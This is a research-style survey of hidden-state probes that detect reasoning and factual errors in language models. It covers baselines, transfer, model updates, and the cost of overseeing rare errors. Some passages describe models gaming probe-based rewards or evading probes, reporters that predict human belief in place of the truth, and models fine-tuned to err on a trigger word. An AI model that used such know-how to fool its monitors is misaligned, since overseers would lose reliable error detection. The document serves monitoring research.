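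The useful comparison is between a probe and the best predictor anyone can build without hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network computes its hidden states from the text so far, so a probe can never beat an ideal predictor that has the same text. But real predictors fall short of that ideal because they don't fully account for what this particular network does with the text, including which facts it has learned.

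Many studies use easier rivals, such as stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that even average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than that.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

As Xia and colleagues' simulation showed, a score that tracks only a question's difficulty can have a high AUROC and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Researchers measure how well a score separates such answers with a *within-question AUROC*, which compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. A score that tracks only difficulty gets 0.5, no better than guessing.

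Information outside the model also often indicates how difficult a question is. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, the popularity of the person in the question separated correct answers from guesses nearly as well as hidden states did.

### Comparisons across questions

Hidden states show their clearest advantage on trivia questions. Xi and colleagues found that their probe was better calibrated than stated confidence. They also compared it with a classifier trained on the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probability. For Qwen3-14B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on TriviaQA and an average of 0.81 on the other three datasets, compared with 0.86 and 0.70 for the classifier. However, the classifier did not use the content of the question, so it could not learn that questions about obscure people are harder.

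Kirin also tested whether hidden states add to token probability once facts about each puzzle are included, using a second set of 1,164 logic puzzles. As before, the probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excluded answers that had reached a conclusion by then. Hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.153 over token probability alone. Kirin then added six facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needed. Token probability and these facts together had an AUROC of 0.681, the hidden states had 0.683, and everything combined had 0.734. The gain from hidden states therefore fell to 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. One of the six facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know in real use. Kirin included it because the hidden states also contained that information.

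Subhnil and colleagues set a stricter test in October 2026. They had two open reasoning models, the 4-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3, write at least four solutions to each of about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. Before evaluating any probe, they required it to beat the best method that didn't use hidden states by at least 0.05 in AUROC. For predicting whether a solution was correct, that method combined many small decision trees and used eleven features of the written solution. These included how often the model checked or reversed its work, how long its sentences were, and where the final answer appeared.

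The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features had 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, so the probe did better, but not by the required margin. A simpler classifier using the same features would have had only 0.75 and 0.74, and the probe would have cleared the margin for both models. Whether hidden states appear to add information can therefore depend on how much work went into the text classifier.

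Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the hidden states contained information that the features did not capture. A better method of analyzing the text might have found some of it.

Hidden states may have a larger advantage on trivia than on mathematics because a written solution to a mathematics problem shows signs of difficulty, while the text around a remembered fact gives fewer clues about whether the model learned it correctly. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in which methods they compared with hidden states.

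### Two answers to the same question

When Xi and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the probe's advantage mostly disappeared. Its within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often each answer came up. Picking the answer with the highest probe score raised Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 77%, but majority voting did nearly as well. Both were far less accurate than a perfect selector, which would pick a correct answer whenever the samples contained one.

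Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, removed most of the effect of question difficulty in another way. They had Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B answer each trivia question ten times, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. They then trained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on questions from all but one of the quiz websites and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy was between 55% and 59%, depending on the model and layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting the classifier's threshold did not help.

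The same kind of classifier had labeled 83% of Azaria and Mitchell's ready-made sentences correctly for Llama 2 7B. Many of the false sentences were absurd, such as a claim that zebras fly, so Servedio and colleagues also built a version with false sentences that were plausible to the model. Accuracy at the best layer was still 74% to 77%. The signal became very weak only when the classifier was applied to the model's own answers.

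These results are closer to Xi and colleagues' than they look. An accuracy of 55% to 59% on a balanced set corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57 to 0.63, if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The two models are old and small, but the newer reasoning models did only slightly better.

### Facts a model never writes down

The best case for hidden states within a question comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They argue that models hold more factual knowledge than they express, and give a way to measure it. For a question $q$, take every pair of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. The model's knowledge according to a score $S$ is the share of those pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

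$$K_q = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a})} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\bigr]$$

This is the within-question AUROC, except that ties count as failures. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher average than any score based on its output probabilities.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows scores from Gemma 2 9B. For the "self-check", the researchers showed the model an answer and measured the probability that it would call the answer true.

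| Answer | Right? | Token probability | Self-check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives "Volvo", a right answer, only an 8% chance of being correct. It would help choose an answer but would be a poor guide to whether that answer is right.

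The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its share of correctly ranked pairs was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

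The practical gain was much smaller. Averaged over the three models, 21.2% of answers were right when each model always wrote the most probable next token. Majority voting raised this to 22.0%, and picking the answer with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. If the researchers added the right answer to the candidates whenever it was missing, the probe's picks were right 32.0% of the time.

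Two differences probably explain why these results look better than Xi and colleagues'. Gekhman and colleagues counted each different answer once, including wrong answers that the model rarely gives, while Xi and colleagues scored actual samples, in which common mistakes appear many times. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe on right and wrong answers to the same question, so it had to learn more than which questions are hard.

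The study did not compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers. The probe learned from graded examples, while none of the output-based scores did. The study is good evidence that these models' output probabilities leave out some of what the models have learned, but weaker evidence that a classifier trained on the text could not make the same distinctions.

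Kirin compared its probe with classifiers trained on the text, which performed about as well. In 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same logic puzzle, the probe gave the right answer a higher score 74% of the time. A simple classifier based on which words appeared in the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time, and a fine-tuned language model did so 72% of the time. Token probability and the facts about the puzzle reached only 52%, so the probe was detecting more than difficulty.

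Timing seems to explain much of this. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one. The probe ordered 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. Both the probe and the text readers may have picked up signs that the model was about to rush. The probe ordered 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics problems and 57% on the same puzzles with an earlier version of the model. Neither result rules out guessing.

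### When repeated answers are available

If a developer can sample several answers, the agreement between them is another strong alternative to a probe. Kirin built a baseline from the agreement between four finished answers, their length, their token probabilities and facts about the question. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept. However, a probe can give a warning after 48 tokens of a single answer, before there are finished answers to compare.

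Comparing repeated answers cannot expose an error when they are all the same. Among 1,855 logic answers that matched all the other usable samples, 36 were wrong, and the probe separated these from the right ones with an AUROC of 0.69. Someone who read the answers in the probe's order, from most to least suspect, would still read about 560 right ones on average before reaching a given error, compared with about 910 in random order.

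On 134 of 1,000 trivia questions, Xi and colleagues found that the probe's confidence was far higher than the share of sampled answers that agreed. The model was right on 77% of these questions. The probe's average confidence, about 84%, was much closer to that accuracy than average agreement, about 38%. But a model that is right this often should give matching answers more than 38% of the time, so the method probably counted different wordings of the right answer as different answers. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, would have been a fairer comparison.

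### Three ways for reasoning to fail

So far, every wrong answer has counted as the same kind of failure. Subhnil and colleagues asked whether a probe can also tell why a solution failed, since the remedy depends on the cause. They cut each wrong solution into steps and restarted the model from the beginning and after many of the steps, usually 8 times and sometimes 16, to see how often it still reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is the success rate after step $t$, the best rate at that point or later is

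$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}.$$

They treated a solution as beyond recovery from the first step at which $V_t^*$ was 0.1 or lower. Suppose the success rates at five successive points are 4/8, 0/8, 3/8, 0/8 and 0/8. The zero at the second point doesn't meet this test, because the rate rises to 3/8 at the third. The rate stays at zero from the fourth point onward, so the step that ends there counts as the one that spoiled the solution.

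This gives three types of failure:

- A **capability gap** is hopeless from the start. These made up 53% of the larger model's wrong solutions.
- A **spoiled solution**, which the paper abbreviates as PIT, could have succeeded until one particular step. These made up 38%.
- A **near miss** could still have succeeded at every point the researchers tested. These made up the remaining 9%.

The probe that predicted correctness was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger one. But with the larger model, it rated 80% of capability gaps, 81% of spoiled solutions and 47% of near misses as at least 50% likely to be correct. It was worst at detecting the failures that another attempt was least likely to fix.

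The 50% cutoff makes these figures look especially bad. Only about 17% of the larger model's solutions were wrong, so a calibrated probe will seldom put the chance of success below 50%. A reviewer could catch more errors with a higher cutoff, but would also get more false alarms. The researchers did not measure whether the text features would have missed fewer errors.

The order of the failure types also depended on the probe's training. The original probe scored a spoiled solution higher than a near miss in 76% of pairs. Another probe used the same hidden states but was trained partly on the restart success rates, and it scored the spoiled solution higher in only 40% of pairs. Someone who saw only one probe's results could easily mistake its ranking for a fact about the model.

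One result did favor the network's internals. Subhnil and colleagues used a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates part of a layer using a few active features. A classifier using these features from one wrong solution per problem separated capability gaps from spoiled solutions with an AUROC of 0.721 for the larger model. The best method without hidden states scored 0.666, so the gain was just above the required margin. For the smaller model, the gain was 0.049, just below the margin. When the same classifier used ordinary hidden states, it scored only 0.646 for the larger model, worse than the best method without them. A network can therefore contain useful information in a form that a simple probe does not extract. However, this classifier works only after someone knows that the answer is wrong.

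### Finding the step that spoiled the solution

A probe would save a reviewer the most time if it could identify the bad step. Bad steps tend to come late, typically about three-quarters of the way through the larger model's solutions. A rule that uses only the solution's length can therefore guess the same relative position every time. For a solution with $L$ steps, it picks step $f \times (L-1)$, rounded to a whole number, with $f$ fitted on other problems.

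For the smaller model, this rule came within two steps of the correct step in 46.9% of 2,289 spoiled solutions. A probe trained to find that step averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes gave an advantage of 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, but no clear advantage under the other. For the larger model, the only type of probe tested reached 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

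The hidden states may still contain the location. Because of an error in recording positions, about half of the readings meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy because they are based on a few restarts after roughly every second step. When the researchers labeled 815 of the spoiled solutions twice, with different numbers of restarts, 84 received a different failure type. No predictor could score perfectly against such noisy labels. The result rules out a strong claim for these probes, but not for hidden states in general.

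### A result that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would measure how much adding hidden states improves the strongest method that works without them. That method could be a large language model trained on the same graded answers as the probe. It would read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and should also be given the token probabilities and a measure of how often sampled answers agree in meaning. The researchers should decide in advance how large an improvement they require, as Subhnil and colleagues did.

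Studies should report how much hidden states improve on the text and repeated answers, separately for questions that get both right and wrong answers and for questions on which every sample agrees. A consistent gain of 0.05 or more in both groups, across several kinds of task and some much stronger models, would show that hidden states provide information that is hard to get elsewhere. If the gain were close to zero, a probe might still be worth having, but only because it takes little compute and gives a signal early.

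The test would have to be large. Kirin's second set had only 59 wrong answers in the test data, which left the gain uncertain by almost 0.06 in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.02 would take roughly eight times as many questions. A gain near zero would still be evidence against only the probes tested, since the transcoder features worked where ordinary hidden states did not.

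## Does the signal hold on new subjects, after retraining and without graded answers?

A probe is trained on one model version's graded answers to one collection of questions. In use, people will ask about other subjects, developers will update the model, and for some tasks nobody will be able to grade the answers. A good score on held-out questions from the original collection is weak evidence that the probe will work in any of these cases.

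### Refitting the scale

Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe, unchanged, to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It still ranked Qwen3-14B's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for stated confidence. But the probe's confidence was far too low, with an ECE of 0.398. The model was right on 94% of these answers, compared with 73% on trivia. Assigning 94% confidence to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.053, better than the probe's 0.236.

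A few new labels can fix this kind of fault. Convert the probe's probability $p$ to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit two numbers $a$ and $b$ to graded answers on the new subject:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \sigma(az + b)$$

Suppose the probe assigns three answers confidences of 40%, 55% and 70%. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2.6$, these become 90%, 94% and 97%. A hundred graded answers are enough to estimate an accuracy of 94% to within about five percentage points, and therefore to estimate $b$ roughly.

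This rescaling keeps the ranking the same. If the answer at 70% is wrong and the one at 40% is right, the wrong answer still scores higher afterward, at 97% against 90%. No rescaling that keeps the order can improve the AUROC. A negative $a$ reverses the whole order, which helps only if the signal tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

Repairing a ranking requires fitting new weights to the hidden states, which takes examples of wrong answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that about fifty labeled examples are enough to find the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones on a given task. If half of those examples must be errors and the model errs once in a thousand answers, someone must grade about 25,000 answers to find the 25 errors.

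Good calibration on a new subject doesn't show that the signal still ranks correct answers above wrong ones either. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 open and commercial models on a hard multiple-choice test. The correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and it was close to zero when a second model inferred confidence from hedging words such as "probably". The study covered only signals from the models' outputs, but the two measures can also diverge for a probe, as they did on MATH-500.

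### When the ranking fails

Mathematics may have been an unusually favorable case. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the lowest token probability within the answer usually predicted correctness about as well. The scores are therefore not strong evidence of a general signal for truth. Probes carried over best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, so Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" signals. They could not explain an asymmetry in how probes carried over between trivia and mathematics, which may be related to Xi and colleagues' result.

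*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* reports that the directions in hidden-state space that track correctness are nearly at right angles for different kinds of task. A hidden state can move far along one direction with little change in its score along another, so a probe trained on one task may not detect the signal for another.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with more than 2,000 trained probes. Its score measures how much the remaining answers improve as one discards the least confident ones. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table shows scores for a simple probe on a middle layer, averaged over three sets of short-answer questions.

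| Probe's training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No training: the model's probability for the whole answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

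On short answers, only one trained method ever beat the model's own probability after a change of dataset, and only for one model in the mildest setting, by 0.59 to 0.57. On long answers, the simple probe scored 0.12 or less after every change, but the model's own probability was useless there too. Part of the drop came from the automatic grading. When a language model graded the answers instead, the simple probe kept more of its performance on Llama, scoring 0.31 to 0.55 on short answers from new datasets.

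Probes still worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, so the hidden states still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed. Ordinary tests also hid some bad design choices, such as probing the last layer. On Llama, a last-layer probe scored 0.54 on its own dataset, not far below the middle layer's 0.63. After training on several datasets for a different task, the last-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe scored 0.35.

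Papers disagree about whether probes generalize. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) finds strong generalization to new data for probes on models that grade other models' work. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) finds no reliable, transferable direction for truth with common probing methods across 16 open models. Both may be right about their own tests. Stacey and colleagues found that no two of the papers they surveyed used the same combination of new datasets, and that 46% left out a strong comparison method that needs no training. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence follows output consistency as questions move away from the training data, which may also explain why some probes seem to generalize.

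A probe can become unreliable when only the question format changes. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained probes on six versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Probes trained on multiple-choice questions did not work well on the same kind of question without options. Fine-tuning the network itself to predict correctness worked much better, and even outperformed a probe trained directly on the questions without options. About 1,000 graded answers gave almost as much benefit as 20,000.

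### Does understanding the mechanism help?

If a signal fails because the probe picked up an accidental pattern, a probe based on the model's actual mechanism should hold up better. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested a similar idea in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct, and probes predicted whether those verdicts were right.

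The researchers looked for six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict. They copied the state's components along six directions from one run into another and adjusted the directions until the second run gave the first run's verdict. A probe on these six directions alone had an AUROC of 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder when the programming language changed, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe. Probes on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the advantage did not come from using fewer dimensions.

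For gpt-oss, the method had no clear advantage. The probe was barely better than guessing at the layers where copying almost always transferred the verdict. Directions that control a verdict evidently don't always indicate whether it is right. Even for Qwen3-Coder, most of the gain came from recognizing problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. The probe was no better than others at comparing verdicts on the same problem.

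Changing the task weakened the signal more. Ordinary probes trained on verdicts about programming-contest problems had AUROCs of 0.70 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.83 for gpt-oss on similar problems, but both fell to 0.48 on practical tasks that use software libraries. Probes that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better, largely because they detected problems that the model tends to fail.

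### After the model changes

A probe is fitted to one model's hidden states, so updating the model can break the probe even if the questions stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained safety probes on two small open models to detect things such as harmful requests or private data. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and reran the old probes, making 2,520 comparisons.

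Storing the weights with less precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and in about one case in seven AUROC ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as an operational failure. Across all updates, probes for private data had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that told unsafe requests from safe ones that resembled them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also finds that probes degrade after fine-tuning but not after a loss of precision alone.

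In a targeted test, realigning the hidden states fixed all 111 stale probes without any new labels. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the signal rather than erased it.

After fine-tuning, a probe for wrong answers may be harder to repair than a probe for private data. Fine-tuning can change which questions a model answers correctly, but it doesn't change whether a request contains private data. Realignment might correct for changes in the hidden states and still leave the wrong-answer probe's probabilities inaccurate. Checking those probabilities would take new graded answers after each update.

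Another option is to have a separate, unchanging model judge the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B itself. Classifiers that used only a numerical summary of the text did about as well as probes on the frozen models. A separate judge would still work if the first model's hidden states changed, but it would need checking if that model's accuracy changed. These results also suggest that much of what the probes measured could be learned without access to the model's hidden states.

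### When training rewards the probe's score

Developers can also use a probe's score as a reward in training. This is appealing because a probe takes very little compute to run, but training on the score can destroy the signal. The probe relies on a pattern that accompanied right answers in the original network. Training can raise the score by improving the answers, or by changing the hidden states without improving the answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

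*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this effect with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. With a fixed probe, training quickly produced the desired probe scores without removing the unwanted behavior. Behavior improved when the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, and a new probe could still detect the property afterward. Refitting needs labeled examples, so a similar method for correctness would need graded answers.

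In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in long answers, and the model had to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores were part of the reward. During training, the scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could affect its score only through the text it wrote, not by shifting its own hidden states.

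The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. The rest came from corrections, which required the probes to keep running. After training, the monitoring probes still caught 56% to 61% of the false claims, and 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false. The scoring probes worked equally well on the trained model and on the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues caution that further training might still teach a model to evade the probes. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, supplied the grades for training the probes and judged the final results, so any consistent mistakes it made would affect both.

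Xi and colleagues' method, which trains a model to state a probe's scores, carries less of this risk because a program computes all the scores before training begins.

### When nobody can grade the answers

Graded answers are scarcest for the tasks where people most need help, such as checking an argument that no expert can follow. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center illustrated the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The camera shows the diamond in place, but a thief may have tampered with the camera. The system's hidden states might contain the information that the diamond is gone, and the owners want a second network, the "reporter", to extract that information.

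The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know what happened. A reporter could pass this training either by describing what the system has inferred about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same reports until someone fools the camera, and that is when the owners need an accurate report.

A correctness probe has the same problem. Suppose people grade 1,000 answers and accept 50 that are convincing but wrong. A probe that detects correctness perfectly fails to match those 50 grades, so fitting favors a probe that predicts the graders' opinion and matches all 1,000.

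Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues tried to avoid grades altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They relied on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question, whoever is asking. The method works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no".
2. Record a hidden state for each version. Subtract the average "yes" state from all the "yes" states, and do the same for "no", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word is there.
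3. Fit a probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ of being true, by minimizing

$$\bigl(p_+ - (1-p_-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from always answering 50%. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. The loss is zero whether the probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" or the reverse, so the method needs other information, such as a few graded questions, to tell which end of the scale means "true".

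This method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly, across six models and ten datasets. It also stayed accurate when prompts encouraged wrong answers. Its weakness as a confidence signal is that the second term pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1 regardless of the model's confidence.

A more basic objection is that many things besides truth satisfy the formula. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each question, the resulting probes often sorted the questions by that word. Such a probe can call "yes" true for every "Banana" question and "no" true for every "Shed" question and still be consistent. When the text included the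 opinion of a character called Alice, probes often tracked her opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about widely repeated statements applies here too, because a probe that tracks popularity would rarely call both a statement and its denial true.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

A more practical approach is to train a probe on questions people can grade and hope that it works on harder ones. Researchers can test this with hard questions whose answers they know but withhold from training. Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), using small models fine-tuned to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts that didn't trigger these mistakes and tested them on prompts with "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the difference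 in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

This is encouraging, but the models had been trained to make those errors on cue and could still answer correctly when "Bob" wasn't in the prompt. When a model makes an ordinary mistake on a hard question, its hidden states may not contain the right answer. Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on easy questions often improved answers to hard ones nearly as much as training on hard questions did. But they measured the accuracy of the answers, not whether a confidence signal could be used to find the remaining errors.

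Xi and colleagues' results include a rough test of that, because they trained the probe on TriviaQA data and SimpleQA is far harder for Qwen3-14B. The probe's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was 0.743 on TriviaQA but 0.561 on SimpleQA, only a little better than guessing.

A probe trained on easy questions, where accuracy is high, will tend to overestimate accuracy on hard ones. If people cannot grade any of the hard questions, they will not have the hundred graded answers needed to refit the scale and correct this.

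### Evidence from larger models

Most published tests used open models with about 3 to 30 billion weights, and larger models might do better. Tao and colleagues found that larger models generally had more reliable confidence in their outputs, though the improvement leveled off with size. Some of the smallest models were close to guessing. Nobody knows whether probes follow the same pattern in the strongest current models.

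The closest report from a leading developer is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether probes in Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed such probes in its products. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until the researchers changed how they combined information from different tokens. Disguised harmful requests remained a problem. The best probes made about as few errors as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% of requests to a language model reduced errors further, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

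These probes read the user's request, so they give no direct evidence about wrong answers. No developer appears to have published a comparable test of correctness probes on a current leading model. Such a test would need many graded mistakes. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, and fewer people are qualified to recognize them.

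## Would such a signal make oversight of rare errors workable?

Even if a developer had a probe that kept working on new subjects and after every update, people would still have to act on its warnings. Whether the probe makes rare errors manageable depends on how many warnings are false, whether anyone can measure how many errors it misses, and how people respond to it.

### One real alarm in 63

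Take 10,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and a signal that catches 80% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 508 | about 9,492 | 10,000 |

A reviewer now reads 508 outputs, about a twentieth of the original workload. But only one in 63 of those outputs contains an error, and the signal misses two other errors, so the reviewer never reads them.

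The reason is the base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong. Write $q$ for the base rate, $s$ for the share of errors caught and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{s}{f}.$$

Here an alarm multiplies the odds of an error by 0.80/0.05 = 16, but those odds start at 1 to 999. With one error in 10,000 outputs, only about one in 626 alarms from the same signal would be real.

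For one alarm in ten to be real, the odds must rise from 1 to 999 to 1 to 9, so $s/f$ has to be 111. A signal that catches 80% of errors needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%, which leaves 72 false alarms alongside the 8 real ones.

Hospital laboratories have the same problem when they look for blood samples labeled with the wrong patient's name. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a detector by Graham and others that had high overall accuracy. In a simulation where mislabeling was rare, the share of its alarms that were real ranged from 1% to 67%, depending on the threshold. A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be real but misses more errors.

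### What an AUROC of 0.8 or 0.9 can deliver

AUROC is easy to relate to the false-alarm rate if the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. The table makes that assumption for the same 10,000 outputs. Its last three columns describe a threshold that catches 8 of the 10 errors.

| AUROC | Errors caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate when catching 80% | Outputs flagged | Real alarms |
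|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 36% | 3,640 | 1 in 455 |
| 0.90 | 57% | 17% | 1,665 | 1 in 208 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 6.9% | 696 | 1 in 87 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.7% | 80 | 1 in 10 |

The signal in the first example would need an AUROC of 0.96, or 0.99 for one in ten alarms to be real. Xi and colleagues' probe reached 0.95 on the trivia collection it was trained on and averaged 0.81 on three others. Those scores also cover all of a model's errors, so the signal will probably do worse on a very good system if the few mistakes it makes are mostly confident errors.

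Real scores rarely follow bell curves, and departures from that shape matter most at strict thresholds. Two signals with an AUROC of 0.9 could catch very different shares of errors at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so researchers should report that share directly for this use.

A reviewer using a signal with an AUROC of 0.9 would still catch more than half of the errors by reading only the most suspect 5% of outputs, compared with 5% of the errors if they chose outputs at random.

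At Lijo's 27 minutes per check and one error in a thousand outputs, checking every output is worthwhile only if catching an error saves more than 450 hours of work. With a signal that flags 80% of errors and 5% of correct outputs, checking only the flagged outputs is worthwhile if catching an error saves more than about 29 hours. Just one in 4,746 unflagged outputs is wrong, so checking those as well is worthwhile only above roughly 2,100 hours, or a year of someone's work. A signal can therefore be useful even when 62 of every 63 alarms are false, as long as reviewers find the error in the remaining one.

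### How many outputs someone has to grade

These calculations take the base rate and the catch rate as known. Measuring them is expensive when errors are rare. If a system's true error rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ outputs is $(1-q)^n$. To rule out a rate of $q$ or higher with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

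To show that a system errs less than once in 10,000 outputs, checkers must therefore review about 30,000 outputs without finding an error. If they find one, the total rises to about 47,000. At 27 minutes each, 30,000 checks take 13,500 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work.

The catch rate is even harder to measure, because only errors provide evidence about it. If a signal catches 8 of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 44% to 97%. Narrowing that interval to about ten percentage points either way takes roughly 60 errors. A system that errs once in a thousand outputs makes about 60 errors in 60,000 outputs, and someone has to grade all 60,000 to find every error.

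Grading only the flagged outputs would take much less work, but it would reveal only the errors that the signal caught, not the two among the 9,492 unflagged outputs. Planting errors would also save work, but a probe may respond differently to planted errors than to natural ones, especially if it was trained on planted errors, as Goel and colleagues' probe was.

The false-alarm rate takes almost no work to measure. When nearly all outputs are correct, it is close to the share of all outputs that the signal flags, which a program can calculate without anyone grading the outputs.

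### Calculating the probability of a rare failure

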